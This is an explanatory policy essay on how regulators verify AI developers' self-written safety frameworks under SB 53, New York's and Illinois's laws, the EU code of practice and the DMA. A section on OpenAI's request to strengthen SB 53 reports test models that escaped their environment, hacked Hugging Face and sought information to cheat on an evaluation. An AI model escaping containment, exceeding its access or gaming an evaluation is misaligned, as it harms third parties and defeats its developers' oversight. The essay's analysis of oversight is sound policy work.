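# How regulators can verify compliance when the AI developer defines the standard

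## When the law lets a firm design its own compliance

Self-specified compliance is compliance with a legal duty whose content the regulated firm writes itself. In most regulation, a public body sets a standard, such as a speed limit or an emissions cap, and an inspector measures the firm against it. Several recent technology laws instead state a goal or require a plan, and let the firm decide what it will do. The regulator then has to verify compliance without letting the firm define it as whatever the firm had already decided to ship.

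California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train) and that, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires such a company to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that states which severe risks it assesses, at what thresholds it acts and with which safeguards. The statute lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It leaves the developer to decide where those thresholds lie, which tests should detect them and which safeguards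 should follow. Under section 22757.15, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models with the same safeguards, and only one would be in breach, because it had promised more.

### Why legislators leave the content to the firm

The developer knows far more about its models than any government office, and the models change faster than legislatures can write rules. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that a fixed rule requires a regulator to know in advance which actions or outcomes are acceptable, and that AI systems vary too much in construction and use, and change too quickly, for a regulator to know this. Their example is a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate through zip codes, and the ban may hinder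 a developer trying to find and fix the problem. They would rather require firms to manage risk continuously, under human oversight. California's legislators evidently expected even their definitions to become outdated, since section 22757.14 of the code requires a state department to reconsider every year, starting by January 2027, whether terms such as "frontier model" need updating.

In exchange, the legislature gives up a common standard. Companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), so the thresholds differ from firm to firm. These differences matter because one company's precautions protect the public less if its competitors do not take comparable ones. The legislature also gives up at least part of the decision about how much risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes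 that safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, in contrast with risk management in aviation and nuclear power.

### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which government steps in. If a factory handles toxic chemicals, a rule can prescribe means, such as a particular ventilation system. It can instead prescribe an outcome, such as keeping workers' exposure below a stated level, and let the factory decide how to achieve it. Or it can require the factory to plan for the risks, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a rule of this kind in 1992, eight years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Firms must analyse what could go wrong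 in each chemical process, write operating procedures to prevent it, and arrange a compliance audit every three years, but they largely choose their own precautions.

Requiring specific methods works well when firms are similar and their technology is stable, because the government can then work out one good solution for all of them. Requiring specific outcomes works when the government can measure those outcomes cheaply. When neither condition holds, requiring firms to plan their own compliance may be the only workable option.

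Frontier AI fits that description, mainly because the technology keeps changing and a regulator cannot wait for catastrophes to measure safety. Variety among firms is probably the weakest reason. Coglianese and Crum's point about variety concerns AI as a whole, whereas Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies.

A duty to plan achieves little if firms have no reason to plan well, and Coglianese and Lazer offer a simple model of when they do. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost Cp. Once it has a plan and knows what the plan involves, it decides whether to carry it out, for a payoff M that may be negative. The regulator can attach an expected penalty P1 to not planning and an expected penalty P2 to planning without following through. With no penalties, the firm plans only if the expected payoff E(M) exceeds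 Cp, and carries out the plan only if M turns out to be positive. With a penalty P2, the firm will also carry out a plan at a loss, as long as the loss is smaller than P2.

Sometimes regulators only need to enforce the planning. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing that use but does not require them to act on the plans. Even so, about 80% of facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

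Requiring firms to carry out their plans without also enforcing the planning itself can discourage them from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. The expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning uncovers a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator would force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning.

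Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to follow through, and that this is the hardest situation. The regulator then has to judge both the plans and how firms carry them out. If it cannot judge the plans, they expect firms to write the ones that cost them least. SB 53 penalizes a firm for failing to publish a compliant framework and for departing from the one it published. Neither penalty clearly applies to a framework that covers every listed subject but sets its thresholds too high.

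### Enforced self-regulation

An older proposal deals with this gap by requiring the state to approve the firm's rules. The criminologist John Braithwaite set it out in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) and developed it with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Braithwaite started from the view that companies are often better able than government to police themselves, but not necessarily more willing. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew when to expect the visit.

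Under enforced self-regulation, the government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Public interest groups can comment on the rules before an agency approves them or sends them back as too lax. Breaking the approved rules is illegal. The company polices itself through an independent compliance group, and government inspectors mainly audit that group. If management overrules the group, the group's director must report this to the agency or face criminal liability.

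Approval need not be very slow. American coal mine operators wrote their own plans for roof support and dust control, and officials told Braithwaite that most approvals took a couple of person-days, though an innovative plan could take up to 30. Ayres and Braithwaite would not let firms write every rule. They argue that the limit on coal dust in mines should be national and non-negotiable, and that a mine that cannot meet it should go out of business. They also concede that companies would write rules that help them evade the spirit of the law, and that company lawyers would go over the text more carefully than any official. They reply only that they strongly suspect simple rules for one firm would be no easier to evade than complex rules for all firms.

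SB 53 shares two parts of this design, the firm-written rules and the public penalty for breaking them. However, section 22757.12 requires a developer only to publish its framework, not to get an agency's approval first. Coglianese and Lazer observe that advance approval becomes prohibitive when a regulator faces many sites, but California faces only a handful of companies, so the number of firms does not explain the omission. A shortage of officials who can judge the frameworks would be a more serious obstacle.

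### Three regimes compared

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires gatekeepers, large platform companies designated by the European Commission, to meet specific obligations, such as letting users easily uninstall apps. Each gatekeeper designs its own measures to meet these obligations and must demonstrate that they work, in part through a yearly compliance report. Cisnal de Ugarte, Fleischer and Hickey (2025) call this model "legally imposed self-regulation" in *The Digital Markets Act*, a study funded by the industry association CCIA Europe. The Commission keeps the authority to interpret the obligations, subject to the EU courts. For many of them, it can also issue a specification decision, which is binding and sets out the measures a particular gatekeeper must take to meet a particular obligation. The study argues that gatekeepers must design their own compliance without knowing what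 the Commission will accept, which is the reverse of the worry about SB 53.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has an accountability principle: whoever decides how to use personal data must comply with the law and be able to demonstrate it. Many of the GDPR's duties are matters of degree, such as keeping data secure to a level that suits the risk. The firm first judges what is enough and, for high-risk uses, records its judgment in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A data protection authority or a court can disagree later.

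The safety-framework laws include SB 53 and, in a different form, the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. SB 53 defines the harm that developers must address, which Brookings summarises as more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But it sets no limit on how probable that harm may be, so the developer decides part of the goal as well as the means.

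| Regime | Who fixes the goal | Who fixes the means |
|---|---|---|
| DMA | The legislature, obligation by obligation | The gatekeeper, unless the Commission specifies the measures |
| GDPR | The legislature, largely as general principles | The firm, subject to later disagreement from authorities and courts |
| SB 53 | The legislature names the harm; the developer decides how much risk of it to accept | The developer |

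### Following the plan and having a good plan

Verification can therefore mean two things. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a firm does what its own document says, from an adequacy review, which checks whether following that document would reduce the risk enough.

A developer's framework might promise extra safeguards once a model can correctly answer 90% of a set of expert questions about biological weapons. If its new model scores 75%, the company can run the test on schedule, record the score and release the model without those safeguards. A reviewer checking compliance with the framework would find nothing wrong. A reviewer checking whether the framework is adequate might find that models scoring 60% already give a novice substantial help. In that case the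 threshold is too high, and the company has released a dangerous model while complying with its framework.

Something similar happened in American meat and poultry plants. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required each plant to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, choose the points at which to control them, set limits and monitor those limits. The department had inspectors in every plant, but according to a congressional audit that Coglianese and Lazer recount, they could evaluate only whether a plant carried out its plan, not the plan's design. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were fewer than 1% of all plants, so the rate may not hold for the rest. These findings also do not show that the programme failed. The prevalence of Salmonella fell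 by about 10 to 60% after it began, depending on the product, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

### How a self-written standard loses its force

A firm's own standard can stop constraining the firm if the wording is vague, or if the firm presents evidence selectively, revises the standard, or makes claims that nobody outside can check.

Vague rules leave nothing definite to breach. Ayres and Braithwaite expected firm-written rules to solve this problem, because a rule for a single company can be exact. A law that asks only for "true and fair" accounts, by contrast, is hard to enforce because every accountant reads it differently. AI developers have mostly not written exact rules. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median of 18% and a maximum of 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may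 consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. These scores measure what the companies wrote, not what they do, and the criteria draw on industries with decades more practice. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the companies could have made firmer commitments.

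Even a firm that writes precisely can be selective about what it examines or reports. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot, especially if fixing it is expensive. This matters because hazards that only the firm can see are a main reason for letting it write the plan. Inspection may not catch the omission. In the early years of a similar programme for seafood, federal inspectors visited each processor once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line was not running, so they had only paperwork to review. An AI developer that chooses its own tests and publishes summaries of the results has similar room to leave things out.

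If a standard becomes inconvenient, the firm may be able to rewrite it. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Firms need some freedom to revise, because the case for self-written standards rests on adaptability. But Stelling and colleagues found commitments that appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a firm is adapting its standard or backing away from it. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company's looser standard can give another a reason to loosen its own.

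Even a precise, complete and stable commitment is worth little if only the company can see whether it has kept it. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who implement a safety framework and almost everyone else, including the company's own board and senior management. Publication only partly narrows this gap. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audit exists.

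## How a developer's safety framework becomes a legal duty

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before any law required them to. A company that ignored its own framework then could expect criticism, but no regulator had a specific penalty for it. SB 53 created one in California, taking effect on 1 January 2026 according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois have since adopted close copies, and the EU gets a similar result from a code of practice that developers choose to sign. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus forming around published frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

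### From promise to penalty in California

SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the developer's use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, internal governance, the use of existing standards, and the criteria for updating the framework. Finally, it must address the risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

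The framework has to describe only how the developer "approaches" each subject. Under SB 53, for instance, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not have to hire any. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this part of the California and New York laws a "self-described policy commitment".

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any new model until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon and reported the results. SB 53 does not require this test, but once the developer publishes the promise, skipping the test violates the law, and California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. If the developer also announces that it followed its framework, it may commit a second violation, because the law prohibits materially false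 or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

If the framework had promised outside testing "where appropriate", the attorney general would have to show that testing was appropriate for this model, and the company could easily argue that it was not. Disagreements of this kind have already begun, including one over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

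The public learns about a developer's compliance mainly from the developer. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's risk assessments under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and what else the company did to follow the framework. Developers below the revenue threshold publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

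A model can also be dangerous before its release, so large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they specify "another reasonable schedule" and tell the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers publish the framework on their websites but do not send it to the office, and no official has to read it.

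### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court applying that rule would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable, whatever the developer's own documents said. The amended law replaces the original article with one modelled on SB 53 and drops the prohibition. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026).

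The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and covers the same ten subjects. However, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. That wording might help an attorney general argue that a vague framework does not comply, though it does not tell the developer where to set a threshold.

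New York's more important addition is an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the law. A developer needs this office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The rulemaking clause in the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also allows the office to consider further reporting and publication requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. The clause covers information "to facilitate safety and transparency", so it gives the office a clear basis for requiring more disclosure but a much weaker one for setting its own risk thresholds.

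Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It adds an annual independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its most significant difference from the other two laws. It also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to make their claims easier to verify.

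| State | Framework duty starts | Other duties | Office that receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports from the same date | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (RAISE) | 1 January 2027 | Transparency and incident reports, and a disclosure statement, from the same date | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois (SB 315) | 1 January 2028 | Transparency and incident reports, and a disclosure statement, from 1 January 2027; annual audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

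Before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, it must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the state's law. The statement is a kind of registration that lists the developer's name, addresses, main owners and contacts.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to write and follow a framework begins only on 1 January 2028. During 2027, large developers will have to publish summaries of assessments conducted under a framework that Illinois does not yet require them to have. The penalty for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" has no separate start date, so the attorney general could perhaps argue that it applies in 2027 to a framework the developer already has. The gap matters little in practice, because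 the same companies must have frameworks under California's law and, from January 2027, New York's.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act directly requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no revenue test. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

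The Act does not explain in detail how to assess or mitigate risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides much of that detail. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, and the first is to write, follow and update a safety framework.

The chapter is much more specific than SB 53 about what goes into the framework. A signatory must define and justify measurable tiers of risk, based largely on what a model can do. It must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory promises not to go ahead with a model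 unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

The signatory still writes the criteria for which risks are acceptable. But it must send its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it, generally without redactions. It must also give the office a report on each model, normally by the time of release, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. EU officials therefore see the company's reasoning, while California's officials may see only what the public can read online.

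Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and must show the Commission that it does so by some other adequate means. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Commission also says it may take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

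Under the Act, only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption that a company complies, and a code of practice is not one. So if a developer that signed the code followed a framework that left a serious risk unaddressed, the Commission could still find that it had breached the duty to mitigate that risk. SB 53 contains no comparable duty for California's attorney general to enforce.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, and its AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and impose fines. Those powers let it carry out an adequacy review as well as a compliance review. How well it does so depends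 on its staff and on how confidently they can tell a company that its thresholds are wrong.

### When a developer weakens its framework

A developer's duty to follow its own framework is weak if it can freely change that framework. New York and Illinois copy SB 53's rule that a large developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. All three laws also require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate".

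None of the laws requires the new version to protect the public as well as the old one did. They do not define "material" or set a standard for an adequate justification. The developer also does not have to wait before relying on the change. Suppose a company finds that a nearly finished model exceeds one of its thresholds, and the safeguards that its framework requires would take six months to build. Under the text of SB 53, it could raise the threshold, release the model and publish the change up to 30 days later. It would have to summarise its risk assessments at release, and anything misleading in that summary would be a violation, so it could not safely hide what it had done. The main consequence would be damage to its reputation.

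The EU code sets more requirements for the substance of a framework. A signatory must keep its framework at least "state of the art" and record every update in a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. At least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing, it must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has been following it. A signatory can loosen a threshold without permission, but the AI Office receives the new text within days and can object that it no longer meets the Act's requirements.

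Two real amendments show how hard it can be to apply such rules.

#### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their capabilities outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer commits the company to do so unilaterally. It separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

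Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing its old commitment. Its tests had often raised too much concern for it to call a model safe, without showing that the model was dangerous. The company had hoped governments would follow with their own rules, but they had not. And some safeguards the old policy envisaged for very capable models, especially security against the best-resourced states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and to have the reports reviewed externally in some circumstances.

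Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but told Time that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger rise gradually without any single moment that raises alarm. The change also makes the policy harder to verify, because outsiders can often tell whether a company paused, but it is much harder to show that its leaders secretly believed they were ahead or thought a risk was significant.

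The amendment came eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the law may not have covered it. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its obligations under SB 53, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. If the law accepts this separation, a company can put its most ambitious promises in a document that the state cannot enforce. California's attorney general could challenge the separation, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But a company that expected to lose that challenge would have a reason to stop making the ambitious promises.

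#### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. In April 2025 the company published a second version, which added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could do so only if it first confirmed that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

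The clause rests on the argument that one company's precautions achieve less when its competitors take none. That can be true of a specific danger, such as instructions for a particular weapon. But if every developer reasons this way, the industry's standard may fall towards that of its least careful developer.

If OpenAI invoked the clause to lower its safeguards, it would be applying its framework rather than modifying it, so the 30-day rule in the state laws would not clearly apply. The public would have to rely on OpenAI's promise to announce the adjustment. A regulator checking compliance would also have to investigate the competitor, since OpenAI's obligations would depend on what that company had released.

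Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to another part of the same revision. The earlier framework had called for testing fine-tuned versions of a model, meaning versions that OpenAI had trained further for a particular purpose. Adler pointed out that the new framework narrowed this requirement and that OpenAI's list of changes did not mention it. He accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, and he thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it, but he wanted OpenAI to disclose the change. Under SB 53, a company in this position would have to publish a justification for a material modification, but it is unclear whether it must list each change separately. The EU code's changelog comes closer to what Adler asked for.

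### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to warn against a patchwork of state rules and ask him to harmonise the state's with national and global standards. A year later, the company asked California to make the law stricter.

The reason was an incident in late July 2026. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI's models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, though SB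 53 did not require it to.

Under the statute's definition of a "critical safety incident," a developer may not have to report a break-in at another company that injures nobody. It must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if death or bodily injury results. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the law reserves that term for mass casualties or enormous property damage. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it only if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but use the same definition, so neither law would have closed this gap.

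OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal controls.

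Under the existing law, a company describes how it approaches the risks of internal use and could choose to monitor training lightly, but OpenAI's proposal would have the state name a type of conduct and require every large developer to look for it. Each company would presumably still design its own monitoring, and someone would still have to check whether that monitoring worked.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could protect OpenAI from competition, since smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. He also said the protections might be necessary anyway. SB 53's framework duties already exempt smaller developers, so the competition objection is stronger if the new duty covers them or if other legislatures copy it more widely. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's earlier engagement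 with the bill, found OpenAI's account of having supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed its request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

OpenAI made the request on 21 August, in the final days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that the changes could pass in time. The company had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the amendment failed.

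### The federal bills

Congress could replace this arrangement. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the bill, which has sponsors from both parties, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

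Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version, and there are now two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in how much of the standard the developer would still write.

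Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would change this least because it sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would still choose their own thresholds. But a regulator that can block a model has to form some view of what is too dangerous, and companies would soon write their frameworks with that view in mind.

The MONITOR Act would give the state the most control over release decisions, by requiring government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Officials would approve the model itself, rather than the company's rules as in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. A developer could no longer release a model merely because it fell below a threshold in the developer's own framework. However, the government would need enough expertise to judge each model quickly, and the difficulty of doing this is why legislators relied on firm-written frameworks in the first place.

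The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so officials could set at least one standard themselves. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so the victim of a hack like the one on Hugging Face would not need to show that the developer had broken its framework. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

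None of the three is law, and AI legislation has had poor prospects in the House. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Meanwhile, an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets.

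The three new proposals would not override stronger state laws, so developers might have to satisfy both federal and state requirements. California and New York would let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule in place of their incident-reporting rules, but not in place of the framework duty. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole act, provided that the federal law also required independent audits at least as strict as those in the Illinois act.

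## Compliance reports under the Digital Markets Act

A gatekeeper's compliance report under the DMA goes to the European Commission, which can reject the company's account, whereas SB 53 does not require any official to read a developer's framework. Article 8 of the DMA puts the burden of demonstrating effective compliance on the gatekeeper. In principle, Google, for example, has to show that its search page treats rival services fairly, rather than wait for someone to prove that it doesn't.

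### From report to decision

Under Article 11, a gatekeeper's first report is due about six months after the Commission designates it, with an update at least once a year. The gatekeeper sends the Commission a confidential version and publishes another. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Second Wave of DMA Compliance Reports* (2025), the Commission's template has the gatekeeper describe the situation before each measure and explain how the measure achieves compliance. The Commission also asks for indicators of whether the measure works, but lets the gatekeeper choose the ones by which others should judge it.

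The Commission then questions the company and hears from its competitors and customers, partly in public workshops. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes this "constant regulatory dialogue" as the main way of enforcing the Act. If dialogue fails, the Commission can open formal proceedings, demand information, send the company its preliminary findings and finally adopt a non-compliance decision, which can include a fine. Specification decisions are separate from these proceedings and do not assess whether the company has complied (European Commission, 2026).

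The Commission rarely opens formal proceedings. The DMA has 23 obligations, and by April 2026 the Commission had designated 23 services. That makes more than 500 possible pairings of obligation and service, although some obligations concern only certain kinds of service. The Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings. Most of the checking therefore happens in private conversations, and the public version of the report is the main evidence available to outsiders.

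### What the reports contain

Six of the seven gatekeepers file their reports each March. The table uses counts from Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports* (2026), a post on the publisher's competition law blog. "Provisions changed" is the number of the Act's provisions for which the gatekeeper changed how it complies.

| Gatekeeper | Pages, 2024 | Pages, 2025 | Pages, 2026 | Provisions changed, 2025 | Provisions changed, 2026 |
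|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 211 | 211 | 225 | 3 | 7 |
| Apple | 12 | 240 | 299 | 2 | 6 |
| Amazon | 32 | 178 | 178 | 0 | 1 |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | 52 | 56 | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 57 | 76 | 79 | 0 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 421 | 433 | 434 | 3 | 7 |

Amazon's report grew from 32 pages to 178 in a year, although by this count Amazon changed nothing about how it complied. It only added detail to a first report that several interested parties had found too sketchy. Apple's grew from 12 pages to 240, while Apple changed its approach to two provisions. The extra detail is useful, because a competitor cannot assess a measure described in a single sentence. But page count mostly reflects how fully a company describes its measures, and a company can describe an inadequate measure at great length. The last three pages of Apple's 299-page report of 2026 may be among the most useful for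 checking its conduct, because they contain performance figures on interoperability (how well other companies' products work with Apple's) that the Commission had forced Apple to disclose.

A short passage can also leave out a real problem. Until 2026, Alphabet's reports spent only three sentences on the duty to allow alternative app stores. Alphabet said Android already complied because users could install apps and app stores from outside Google Play. Companies that relied on this route complained that Android made it too cumbersome and put users off. In its 2026 report, Alphabet said it was working on a simpler process with fewer permission screens, and on a programme that would let users install registered app stores from a link.

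The number of changed provisions is more informative than the number of pages, but it depends on what counts as a change. Wolters Kluwer's 2025 post listed five provisions for which Meta's report that year presented specific measures, while its 2026 post records no changes by Meta in that same 2025 report. A change may also make things worse. Microsoft changed its approach to seven provisions in 2026, and one of those changes expanded the purposes for which LinkedIn seeks consent to use members' data. Wolters Kluwer regards this as one of the year's most worrying developments.

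Gatekeepers also have a reason to write least about the obligations that matter most. While the Commission was investigating Apple's restrictions on app developers telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere, Apple's 2025 report gave no view on how it should comply with its obligation to allow this. More generally, announcing a new measure may draw the Commission's attention to it. This may help explain why gatekeepers reported changes under only ten provisions in total across all six reports in 2025, the second year, compared with 27 in 2026.

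#### Whether the reports show effects

A compliance report might show that a gatekeeper introduced a measure, but not that the measure made any difference. In *DMA@2*, De Streel, Bourreau and colleagues (2026) conclude that the reports are not a good basis for understanding the Act's impact. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, published the book with support from Google, Apple and Amazon, as well as some of their competitors and several national regulators.

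The template suggests suitable data, such as how many people switch services or how they respond to a choice screen (a menu that asks users to pick a browser or search engine). Some gatekeepers include far more of this data in their public reports than others, but the reports mostly describe what the companies did, not how people responded. Some gatekeepers told the researchers that they did not consider collecting such data their job. The confidential versions may contain more. De Streel and colleagues recommend that the Commission require every gatekeeper to report a prescribed set of indicators, because they expect companies to volunteer only the figures that suit them.

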